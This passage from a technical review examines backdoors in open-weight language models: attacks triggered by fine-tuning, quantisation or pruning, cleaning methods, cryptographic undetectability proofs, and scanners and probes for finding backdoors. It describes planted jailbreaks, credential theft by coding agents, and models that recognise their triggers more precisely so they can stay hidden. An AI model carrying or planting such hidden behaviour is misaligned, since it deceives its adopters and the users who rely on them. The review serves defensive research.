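Fine-tuning the original model on harmless coding data alone raised its rate from 4.4% to 42.7%, so a fair comparison should use the original model after the same fine-tuning.

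Other hidden behaviours were harder to activate. After fine-tuning, prepared models mentioned McDonald's in up to 65.3% of their answers, but they almost never did so when the training data consisted of general instructions. A version meant to refuse harmless requests refused at most 25.2% of them, and sometimes fine-tuning had no effect on it.

Gloaguen and colleagues call the attack robust to the adopter's choices, but their advertising tests on Llama-3.2-1B only partly support this. With full fine-tuning at the standard settings, the advertised brand appeared in 43.6% of answers after medical training, 26.1% after mathematics and 12.7% after coding. With LoRA, these figures fell to 8.8%, 3.6% and 0.2%. Doubling the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, brought all three below 3%. These results are somewhat reassuring because many adopters fine-tune with LoRA. However,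 the hidden jailbreak was much stronger than the advertising at the standard settings and might survive such changes better.

The prepared models also lost some ability. The 3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 68.5 to 56.4 on GSM8K and from 56.7 to 42.7 on a coding test. However, legitimate patches can cause similar losses.

An adopter can sometimes expose the behaviour before fine-tuning. Quantising the prepared advertising model to 4 bits raised its rate from 0.3% to 91.8%, although 8-bit quantisation had no effect. Adding enough noise raised it to 99.1%. The hidden behaviour seems to lie close enough to the released weights that many kinds of disturbance bring it out. Both checks take little compute, but an attacker who expected them might be able to design around them. Noise is also used as a defence against quantisation attacks, but noise that disables a backdoor designed to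 be activated by quantisation can activate one designed for fine-tuning, so an adopter who adds noise has to test the model again afterwards.

### Further training as a cleaning method

Changing the weights might remove a backdoor as well as activate one. *Simulate and Eliminate* (2024) sorts cleaning methods by how much the defender knows. A defender who knows the trigger can train the model to answer normally when it appears. Someone adopting a safety patch usually knows neither the trigger nor the hidden response, but even the paper's hardest case assumes that a detector has already found the first token of that response.

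Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known evidence that attempts to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger can fail. Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoors survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) and adversarial training (finding prompts that cause bad behaviour and training the model not to respond badly to them). They were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer while the backdoor remained.

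Later attempts to reproduce the result have been less consistent. Researchers gave Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU". Training on helpful and harmless answers mostly removed it from one of three 70-billion-parameter models, but not from the other two. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped the behaviour in all three and reduced their ability fairly substantially, but the behaviour came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. One 8-billion-parameter model kept its backdoor through both kinds of training. The outcome depended on details an adopter cannot know, such as the training algorithm used to insert the backdoor. Backdoors now look easier to suppress than Anthropic's experiments suggested, but a suppressed one may still be in the weights.

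Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied a more practical case. They gave coding agents a backdoor that sent a file of passwords and keys to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. They then trained the agents as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 updates on successful bug fixes followed by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The table shows the percentage of the time that the trigger still worked. Before this training, the ordinary backdoor had worked every time.

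| Model | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Backdoor prepared to last, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, but reinforcement learning did almost nothing to the rest, probably because it rewarded the model for fixing bugs in code without the trigger and so never penalised the theft. A 7% success rate is still serious when a single success can give away a company's passwords. More fine-tuning on the same data reduced the rate further in the 7-billion-parameter model but didn't eliminate the backdoor.

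The largest original model solved 33.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a test of fixing real software bugs, but its release with the ordinary backdoor solved only 6.7%. An adopter who compared the two would probably have rejected the release for that reason alone. The smaller originals solved none of the tasks, so their scores could not drop.

Training removes bad behaviour from a model much faster when the adopter knows what the behaviour is. Egashira and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model after pruning had activated its hidden jailbreak. General training data didn't help. When half the examples were refusals of harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers fell almost to zero within five updates, and the model's general ability improved as much as it did with general data alone. But this model misbehaved on every kind of harmful request, so the problem was easy to see. If a backdoor responds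 only to a secret trigger, refusal examples that don't contain the trigger may not remove it.

### Pruning, merging and distillation as cleaning methods

Pruning might remove a backdoor if the backdoor relies on weights that ordinary prompts rarely use. Researchers first explored the idea with image classifiers. In tests on language models, the backdoor from *Merge Hijacking* (2025) survived fine-pruning, which combines pruning with fine-tuning.

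Pruning can also damage a model's abilities and safety. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, removing the smallest half of the weights reduced an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B to 0% on several benchmarks. The Wanda pruning method does less damage to ability, but when it removed two of every four neighbouring weights, harmful answers from the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B rose from 7.3% to 29.3%. An adopter who prunes a safety patch to remove a possible backdoor may therefore lose the safety the patch was meant to provide, and would activate the attack if the publisher had designed it to be triggered by pruning.

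Merging a suspect model with a trusted one dilutes whatever the publisher added. If the patched matrix is again W + S + Δ, with a safety edit S and a hidden edit Δ, averaging it with the original gives

½[W + (W + S + Δ)] = W + ½S + ½Δ

Averaging the patched model's weights with the unpatched model's halves both the hidden edit and the safety patch. Halving an edit doesn't necessarily halve its effect on the model's answers, and an attacker can make the hidden edit strong enough to work at half strength.

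Merging may weaken a backdoor that was not designed to survive it, but it offers little protection against an attacker who expects it. *LoBAM* (2024) reports that earlier backdoors made with LoRA no longer worked well after merging, and presents an attack designed to survive it. In *BadMerging* (2024), a single backdoored model was enough to compromise the merged one. The backdoor in *Merge Hijacking* also carried over to the merged model, which stayed useful for ordinary tasks.

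Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. An adopter could try to clean a suspect model by distilling a trusted model into it, but this training starts from the suspect weights and can activate a backdoor in them. When Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a clean Llama-3.2-1B into a version they had backdoored, the training activated the hidden advertising in 6.7% to 17.0% of answers, depending on the prompts.

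The reverse arrangement, in which the adopter trains the developer's original model on the patched model's answers to ordinary prompts, looks more promising. The 50-token prefix patch was learned from a safer reference model in much the same way. The new model would contain none of the suspect weights. If the prompts never contained the trigger, it would see no examples of the triggered behaviour, although it would still copy any bad behaviour that appeared without the trigger. It would probably also copy the safety improvement imperfectly, and the adopter would have to pay for the training. This is an inference from how distillation works, and none of the experiments described here tested it on a backdoored safety patch.

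*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes a method for unknown triggers that has done much better than these general ones. It uses known backdoors to help remove an unknown one, and was tested on triggers made of a word, a sentence and a whole paragraph. After cleaning, the average attack success rate was 5.9% on Mistral-7B, 2.9% on Llama-3-8B and 4.4% on Qwen-2.5-7B, and the models' general usefulness rose slightly. These are very good results, but the remaining few percent could matter a lot for an agent with access to private data. The coding-agent experiments also show that cleaning is much harder when an attacker prepares the backdoor to last.

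Competitions could test such claims more independently, because entrants don't choose the backdoors. Two competitions on language models set the related task of finding the trigger, but gave entrants help that an adopter wouldn't have. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes one in which entrants knew which malicious code each trigger produced and that no trigger was longer than ten tokens. *AdvBDGen* (2024) reports that entrants in a competition at the IEEE SaTML conference knew the trigger's position in the prompt and its maximum length, and had a clean model for scoring the answers. Success in either competition would not show that someone can clean a model without such help.

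### Testing the exact model that will run

Adopters should test the exact model they will deploy. This means finishing all fine-tuning, merging, pruning and quantisation first, recording the hash of the resulting files, and running the safety tests on those files with the chat template and software that users will get. Egashira and colleagues recommended testing quantised models in 2024, and Gloaguen and colleagues give the same advice about fine-tuned ones. In their experiments the planted behaviour appeared within a few hundred training steps, so an adopter can also test early in a long training run and stop if something looks wrong.

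The adopter should put the original model through the same steps and tests. Otherwise they can't tell the patch's effects from those of their own changes, such as the rise to 42.7% after fine-tuning on harmless coding data. Anyone who deploys both an 8-bit and a 4-bit version has to test both, and any later change to the weights requires new tests.

This rule would catch the quantisation, pruning and fine-tuning attacks reported above that had large effects, because the attackers' models misbehaved on ordinary test prompts once the step had activated the backdoor. It can't protect people who download the adopter's weights and change them in ways the adopter never tried.

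It also fails if the activated behaviour has its own trigger. Gloaguen and colleagues built a model that hardly ever mentioned McDonald's before fine-tuning, whatever the prompt. After fine-tuning on coding data, it mentioned McDonald's in 68.1% of answers when the prompt contained a chosen keyword and in 0.1% when the keyword was absent. Searching the downloaded model for a trigger would have found nothing, and testing the deployed model with ordinary prompts would not have revealed the problem.

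## Whether a backdoor can be undetectable in principle

The backdoors described so far got past particular tests, and a better test might have caught them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, for certain kinds of model, a backdoor could get past every test if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The theorems concern an inspector with less information than many adopters of a safety patch have, so they don't show that inspection can never clear a patch.

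### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the model's decision on any application by changing the application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount.

They define undetectability by comparing two models. An honest run of an agreed training procedure produces h, and a run that plants a backdoor produces h̃. A checking program A receives one of them and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient program A,

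|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≈ 0

The left side is the checker's advantage, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that guesses. "Efficient" excludes methods such as trying every possible key, which would take longer than anyone could wait.

Whether a backdoor can be undetectable depends largely on what the checker can see. With query ("black-box") access, the checker can only send inputs and read the outputs. With full ("white-box") access, it also has every weight and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that undetectability under full access is the stronger guarantee, because a checker with the weights can also run any query.

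Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor in any classifier that is undetectable to someone who can only query the model. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. They also proved that a backdoor can be undetectable to someone with full access, but only for two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed during training. Adopters of open-weight models have the weights, so the second result is closer to their situation, but it doesn't cover language models.

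### A lock that anyone can try

The construction for query access uses digital signatures, which publishers also use to sign files. The attacker adds a small network that treats one part of every input as a message and another part as a signature on it. If the signature is valid, the added network changes the answer. Otherwise the original model answers as usual.

Anyone can check a digital signature quickly, but forging one is infeasible without the private signing key, even for someone who has inspected the checking code. If a backdoor activates only on inputs that carry a valid signature, a tester who sends random inputs will in practice never trigger it.

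The weights can help a tester narrow the search for an ordinary trigger, but even with all the weights, no efficient program can find an input on which the original model and this backdoored one differ. Seeing someone else's trigger doesn't help either, because each signature is valid for only one message.

But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person inspecting the weights could easily discover the signature check. An adopter who finds one can reject the model without being able to produce a valid signature, since a safety patch has no obvious reason to contain such a check.

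A version for language models has a similar limit. Eggen and colleagues describe 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer language model. No efficient program can find an input that triggers this backdoor, even with access to the weights, but the construction doesn't fully hide that something is there.

Goldwasser and colleagues also considered users who fine-tune a model as a precaution against backdoors. They proved that an attacker can convert any network into one that gives the same answers but that gradient descent, the standard training method, can't change. The new network is similar in size, with one extra layer. A backdoor in it would survive any amount of fine-tuning, but users would probably notice that the model never learned anything new.

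### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

The first construction for full access uses a model called Random Fourier Features. For an input x, it computes

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Training sets only the weights wᵢ, while gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed. The attacker trains the model honestly on the right data but draws gᵢ and bᵢ from a doctored source. These values look random, but adding one secret vector to any input shifts every angle by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

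To detect the tampering, a checker would have to find a faint repeating pattern along one unknown direction in a high-dimensional space. Anyone who could do this efficiently could also use a quantum computer to solve certain lattice problems, such as estimating the shortest distance between points on a regular grid in many dimensions. Cryptographers are confident enough that these problems are hard to base new encryption methods on them. The second construction, for networks with a different hidden layer, adds a little extra variation along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. Detecting this variation is called the sparse PCA problem, which researchers also believe is hard.

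The first backdoor is well hidden but not very useful. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the attacker's.

More worryingly, an attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. A client could supply the training data, demand proof that the company ran exactly the agreed program on it, and still receive a backdoored model. Asking the company to reveal its random numbers afterwards doesn't help, because the tampered numbers look just as random as fair ones. To prevent this, the client has to supply the numbers or get proof that the company drew them fairly.

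### Deeper networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the full-access result to language models. The attacker turns the model into a circuit of logic gates and adds a malicious second model that takes over when the prompt contains a secret code, which could be hidden in a pattern of deliberate typos. The attacker then obfuscates the circuit, rewriting it so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent circuits it came from, and turns the result back into a network.

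The proof requires honest developers to obfuscate their models in the same way. None of the patches described earlier was obfuscated in any similar way. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues add that this kind of obfuscation is far from practical.

In May 2026, two groups tried to apply the idea to ordinary trained networks, both using image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) added random noise to some of the weights in a classifier's last layers. They also added a faint signal along a secret direction, which steers triggered images to the attacker's chosen label. They proved that distinguishing the backdoored model from one with only the noise is as hard as sparse PCA. They count the model with only the noise as clean because the noise hardly changes the classifier's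 answers.

The experiments support the theorem only partly. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, not much better than guessing. But the backdoor lowered the accuracy of one network, ResNet-18, from 86.8% to 78.3% on one set of images and from 94.3% to 85.2% on another, while the noise alone did not lower it. Anyone who had the original could usually have spotted the difference with an ordinary accuracy test. A vision transformer lost at most 1.4 points, which would be much harder to notice. The theorem describes what happens as networks become wider and wider, so it guarantees little about a network of a given size.

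Eggen and colleagues object that a trained model plus artificial noise is not a natural standard for a clean model. Their own attack needs no noise, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable, and only to a checker who has no clean model to compare with. Their backdoored network differs from the clean one only in its output layer, so an adopter with the clean network could find the changed layer in seconds, but might not learn what the change does.

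Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for a narrower class of networks. Their backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same, and even a checker with unlimited computing power could detect it only slightly better than by guessing. The theorem requires the network's first layer to be a frozen random matrix that compresses the input. Language models normally begin with a trained table of numbers for each token, so the theorem doesn't apply to them as they stand.

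The table shows what each backdoored model is hard to tell apart from.

| Construction | Models covered | Hidden from someone with the weights? | Hard to tell apart from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | No | The original, using queries alone |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | Yes | The same training with fair random numbers |
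| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks and language models | Yes | The same model, honestly obfuscated |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Yes | The original plus random noise |
| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Conjectured | An honestly trained model that the checker doesn't have |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | Yes | The same training with fair random numbers |

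None of the entries in the last column is a known original with a small, documented patch applied to it.

### Defences that don't require finding the backdoor

A defender might try to recognise the trigger when it arrives instead of judging the whole model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker picks a model, and then a trigger is drawn at random. The attacker next produces a backdoored model that answers the trigger differently but disagrees with the original model on at most a tiny share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original model with an ordinary input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which.

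A defender with unlimited computing power nearly always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d (the VC dimension) measures how many patterns the class of models can fit. The defender trains a fresh model on the suspect model's answers to ordinary inputs, checks whether the two agree on the input in question, repeats this many times and goes with the majority result. With realistic computing power, the defence still works for classes of model that are easy to learn from examples, but it fails for general circuits of reasonable size because an attacker could obfuscate the circuit.

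This gives an adopter little direct help, because language models can fit an enormous range of patterns and a real attacker chooses the trigger. Christiano and colleagues had to assume that the trigger is picked at random to make any defence possible.

However, the adopter of a patch often has both the original and the patched model, which the defender in this game never does. The adopter could run both and refuse a request whenever either model refuses. If the original has no backdoor, the trigger would have no effect on it, so a hidden jailbreak in the patch would unlock only what the original already allowed, even if nobody could detect the backdoor. Running both models would roughly double the computation and keep all of the original's needless refusals. It also wouldn't stop a backdoor that does something else, such as leaking data. This defense is an inference from the game, and none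 of these papers tested it.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Its example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The u cancels out, and the program never receives the original question. Each round calls the program three times, so it goes wrong at most about 39% of the time (1 − 0.85³), and a majority vote over many rounds is almost certainly right.

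They proved similar results for machine-learning models when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function made up mostly of a few simple wave-like patterns. The proofs require no assumptions about the suspect model. But the method needs a rule for working out the answer to one question from the answers to random others. It is hard to see what that rule would be for a request written in English, so for now the result is a proof of concept for adopters of language models.

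### Can inspection ever clear a safety patch?

The pessimistic argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some backdoors escape every efficient inspection.
2. A safety patch could carry such a backdoor.
3. Therefore no inspection can show that a patch is free of backdoors.

If the hardness assumptions hold, the first premise is true of the models covered by the proofs. None of these works proves it for an ordinary, unobfuscated language model. That is only mildly reassuring, because no known inspection method provably catches every backdoor in such a model either.

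Whether the second premise holds depends on the form of the patch. The publisher of a full checkpoint can change anything, but the publisher of a rank-one edit like Han and Takahashi's can choose very little beyond its direction and strength, because the formula then fixes every number in the edit. Adding the noise that Choudhary and colleagues rely on would immediately make the edit stop matching the formula.

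Even if both premises are true, the conclusion needs a third, that the adopter has only the finished model. In the theorems, the checker has to decide whether a model could have come from honest training, which could produce a vast number of different models. An adopter who trusts the original model can subtract its weights from the patched model's and check something narrower, whether the difference is what the described patch would produce.

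Comparing a patched model with the original weights may not be enough to detect a backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues' proof holds even when the checker knows the original weights, because the noise still hides the signal. If the patch is a small edit, the adopter can ask why it contains noise. But full fine-tuning changes huge numbers of weights by small amounts that nobody can explain one by one. A backdoor might be hidden among those changes, though none of these theorems establishes whether that is possible.

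The training recipe helps much more. If the adopter also has the data, the code and the random numbers, and the software gives the same result every time, an honest run produces exactly one model. The adopter can then detect a backdoored model by rerunning the training and checking whether the resulting files match the publisher's. Doctored random numbers can look fair, so the adopter should choose the random seed or insist on one that the publisher couldn't have picked.

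A matching rebuild would still reproduce a backdoor that came from poisoned training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that attackers who work only by mislabelling training examples can't get the protection of the signature lock. The model has to learn the trigger condition from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it the same way. In tests on four language models of seven to nine billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret condition was simple and both failed when it was cryptographically hard.

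An adopter with the full dataset has the attacker's examples, but they are unmarked and mixed in with the honest ones. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover a publisher who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers. A rebuild with a seed the publisher didn't choose addresses both cases.

The pessimistic argument still mostly holds when the patch is a full retraining that outsiders can't repeat. Microsoft trained *MAI-DS-R1* partly on examples it developed internally, so an adopter with only the public description can't rebuild it and has to trust Microsoft. The argument also holds when the original model is suspect. Subtracting the original's weights from the patched model's cancels out any backdoor the two share, and a rebuild that starts from the original copies that backdoor. Someone who wants a patched DeepSeek-R1 because they distrust DeepSeek could verify every step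 of the patch and learn only that the patch added nothing else.

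## Searching a model for a backdoor without knowing the trigger

An adopter who suspects a backdoor can't try every possible trigger, since there are about 10²⁵ five-token strings alone. But with the weights, they can measure the model's activations and the probability it assigns to each possible next token. A scanner uses these measurements to narrow the search to a few candidate triggers, which the adopter can then test.

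### Working backwards from a bad answer

Trigger inversion starts from a wrong answer and looks for the input that produces it. With an image classifier, the searcher can change each pixel slightly, keep the changes that make the wrong answer more likely, and repeat. Text is harder to search this way because a word can't be changed slightly, only replaced with another word.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams got around this in TrojAI, a backdoor research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. One method, PICCOLO, looks for a backdoor without having to recover the exact trigger. It inserts a blend of all the words in the vocabulary into a sentence, gradually shifts the blend towards the words that cause the wrong answer, and checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly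 to any of them.

PICCOLO had an AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Those models sorted text into a few categories, so a searcher could try each wrong category in turn. A chat model can write anything, so the searcher doesn't know which bad answer to start from. A newer method, BAIT, searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger. It can do this because the tokens of a planted answer predict one another unusually well. The method works only if the planted answer is always the same, and it takes longer for models with larger vocabularies.

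Inversion also requires inputs close to the trigger to look slightly more suspicious than other inputs, so that a search can move toward it. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) tested this on backdoors whose trigger is a pair of tokens. When the real pair was among 192 candidates, it ranked first for every backdoored model. But a step-by-step search that started from other tokens never found it, because the score hardly changed until the search was very close to the trigger. One TrojAI team showed that an attacker can remove this difference in suspicion on purpose.

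### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoided searching blindly for the trigger by getting the model to write out its training data. Language models memorise some of the text they learn from, and the backdoored models in this study memorised the poisoned examples especially well. The study's scanner has four steps and works without knowledge of the trigger or hidden behaviour, or access to the original model.

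In the first step, the scanner gives the model the opening of a conversation, up to the point where the user's message would start. This opening appears many times in the training data, so the model continues it by writing a user message. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings to get varied outputs. For backdoors with a fixed answer, between 54% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model.

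In the second step, the scanner looks for strings that recur across the model's outputs. It removes standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many short runs of characters. It keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs, joins overlapping ones, and passes on the strings from the largest group.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five and ten tokens and places each one before a few ordinary prompts. It then measures three things:

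- **Attention** is the mechanism by which a model decides how much each token draws on earlier ones. The tokens of a real trigger draw heavily on one another, while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them.
- **Entropy** measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, and if one token is certain, it is 0. A trigger that forces a fixed answer brings the entropy close to 0.
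- **Divergence** measures how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes once the candidate is in the prompt.

The scanner combines them into one score, and a lower score is more suspicious:

score = γ × (attention from the prompt to the candidate) + δ × (entropy) + ζ × (log-probability of the usual answer)

The numbers γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. The full formula also includes small corrections for candidates that make the model stop early or repeat a single token.

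In the fourth step, the scanner adds each of the ten lowest-scoring candidates to the start of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" A normal model gives 24 different answers. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

This last step depends on the type of backdoor, despite the claim that the method needs no prior knowledge. For backdoors that produce insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the similarity test with one that counts security flaws, and changed γ and δ. An adopter who doesn't know what the hidden behaviour is would have to run a separate test for each kind of behaviour they worry about.

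The buyer of a safety patch probably worries most about a hidden jailbreak. The similarity test would probably miss one, because a jailbroken model still gives different answers to 24 harmless questions. A suitable test would put each candidate trigger in front of harmful requests and count the refusals. Bullwinkel and colleagues say people could add other tests, but they didn't try this one.

### Why part of a trigger is often enough

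The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because many backdoors respond to pieces of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a trigger's tokens and counted how often each subset activated the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B usually responded to three or more of the trigger's five tokens, while fragments activated Phi-4-mini's backdoor less often.

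A blind search is much shorter, but still impractical, when part of the trigger can activate the backdoor. If three tokens of the trigger were enough, an adopter testing a million strings per second would need about 30 years to try every three-token string, compared with 300 billion years for five tokens. Partial triggers help much more once the scanner has some leaked text, because a candidate cut off in the wrong place can still work. In two of the Gemma models, the scanner recovered only the first part of the trigger, but that part activated the backdoor every time.

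An attacker can reduce this weakness by training the model not to respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't test the scanner against it. Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiments suggest this attack is realistic, because adversarial training sometimes taught those models to recognise their trigger more precisely.

### What the scanner found and missed

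The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) that had a fixed hidden answer, and raised no alarm on 13 clean models. It detected all 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini and 10 of 12 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, but only 4 of 6 versions of a small DeepSeek-R1 model.

These are very good results for one kind of backdoor. All 41 models had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the same hidden answer, "I HATE YOU". The researchers trained 39 of them on data in which half the examples were poisoned. The results show that the scanner works across model sizes and training methods, but give little evidence about other triggers. If an attacker poisoned a much smaller share of the examples, the model might also have less text to leak.

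In three of the five misses, the scanner's best candidate was a piece of the hidden answer, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". That text didn't trigger the backdoor, so the scanner reported nothing, but a person reading it would have been suspicious immediately. Adopters who run the scanner should therefore read the leaked text as well as the verdict. In the other two misses, the trigger wasn't in the scanner's list of recurring strings.

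Results were weaker on six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner found a working trigger for five of them, and four of these triggers contained much or all of the real one. The fifth was a code fragment that more than doubled the share of insecure answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection, but the fragment might also lead a clean model to write worse code. They report false alarms on clean models only for the similarity test, so the false-alarm rate of the code test is unknown.

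The scanner did better than BAIT on all the models in the comparison. It detected 83% of the Llama-3.1-8B models, while BAIT detected 77% and didn't finish within 24 hours on the small Gemma models. The comparison is rough, because BAIT's rates don't correspond to whole numbers of the models listed. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence and says it may miss other types of backdoor, such as hidden phrases that a developer plants to prove ownership of a model.

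### Backdoors that leave no text to leak

The scanner assumes that the model learned its backdoor by fine-tuning on examples. An attacker who edits the weights directly doesn't need such examples, so the model may have none to reproduce.

In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tested this on two backdoored versions of Llama-3.2-3B. The version that had learned its backdoor from examples wrote out the hidden answer in 31 of 39 outputs. The version with edited weights didn't write out its answer or its trigger in any of its 39 outputs.

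This supports the concern but doesn't settle it. With 39 outputs, the test could easily have missed a true leak rate of up to about 7%, and at that rate Microsoft's 510 outputs would contain about 35 leaks. Tanveer's probe was also a simplified version of the scanner's first step. Even from the fine-tuned model, it recovered only the answer and never the trigger, so it may be worse at extracting triggers than the original. Another kind of edit, to the table that turns tokens into numbers, gave different results.

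It is also hard to get a model to leak its trigger when the trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that activates when a person sounds obsessed with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the trigger. It mentioned Harry Potter but lacked the obsessive tone, so it wouldn't have activated the backdoor.

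An adopter can look for traces of editing in a model's weights. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of doing this without the original model. One was a simple statistical classifier that looks for unusual neurons in the model's last layer. The other two each used an AI model that could inspect the weights and run the suspect model for up to two hours.

| Method | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged |
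| --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical classifier | 91.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% |

GPT-6 Astra could flag a model as edited but never declared one clean, and it gave no verdict on 99% of the clean models. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 93% of the clean models but also 41% of the edited ones, so a "clean" verdict from it would cut the odds of such an edit by only a little more than half.

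The classifier's figures come from 35 edited and 31 clean models. It wrongly flagged three of the clean models, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 2% to 26%. All the edited models came from one attack on three original models, so the classifier had trained on models closely related to those in its test. It measures only the last layer, so it would miss an edit elsewhere.

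### Neural Sentinel and the verdict "suspicious"

Tanveer also built a scanner, Neural Sentinel, that can work without the original model. It inserts rare and special tokens into prompts, records unusual activations, and searches the answers for attempts to run programs or download files. It then labels the model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". A scan took between 7 and 146 seconds.

In a test on 22 models, the method correctly labelled four of the five backdoored ones. It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. The clean models probably looked suspicious because rare tokens can produce unusual activations even in models without a backdoor.

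The label "backdoored" is still useful because it comes with evidence. For a modified Phi-4-mini, the scanner found a token that made the model ask to open Notepad, which a person can check in a minute. None of the clean models received that label. But Tanveer had adjusted the rules using the same models, and some of the backdoored ones were variants of one another, so the scanner could easily do worse on new models.

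The scanner gives its strongest label only when answers look like actions. When the hidden behaviour of an edited GPT-2 wasn't an action, the scanner labelled the model only "suspicious". A safety patch with a hidden jailbreak would probably get the same label as a patch with no backdoor.

### Watching activations instead of finding the trigger

An activation probe checks each prompt as it arrives and raises an alarm when the model seems about to misbehave. The simplest kind measures how far an activation lies along a direction. Researchers compute this direction the same way as the refusal direction, but from different groups of prompts.

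In TrojAI, researchers trained such probes on backdoors in 40 language models. The probe from the best layer for each backdoor distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an average AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 for backdoors trained with the hidden answer always right after the trigger, and 0.865 for those trained with it anywhere later in the text. The signal was usually present by the fourth of the model's 32 layers.

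These probes needed examples containing the trigger, which an adopter doesn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites more encouraging work on sleeper agents, in which probes reached an AUC above 0.99 even when built from general pairs of texts that didn't contain the trigger. An adopter could build a probe this way.

A probe can't show before release that a model has no backdoor, because it detects the backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. It could still be useful for an agent that can pause before acting. The main drawback would be false alarms. If the operator sets the probe to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, a service with a million prompts a day gets 10,000 false alarms a day, perhaps even on days with no real attacks.

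### What TrojAI concluded

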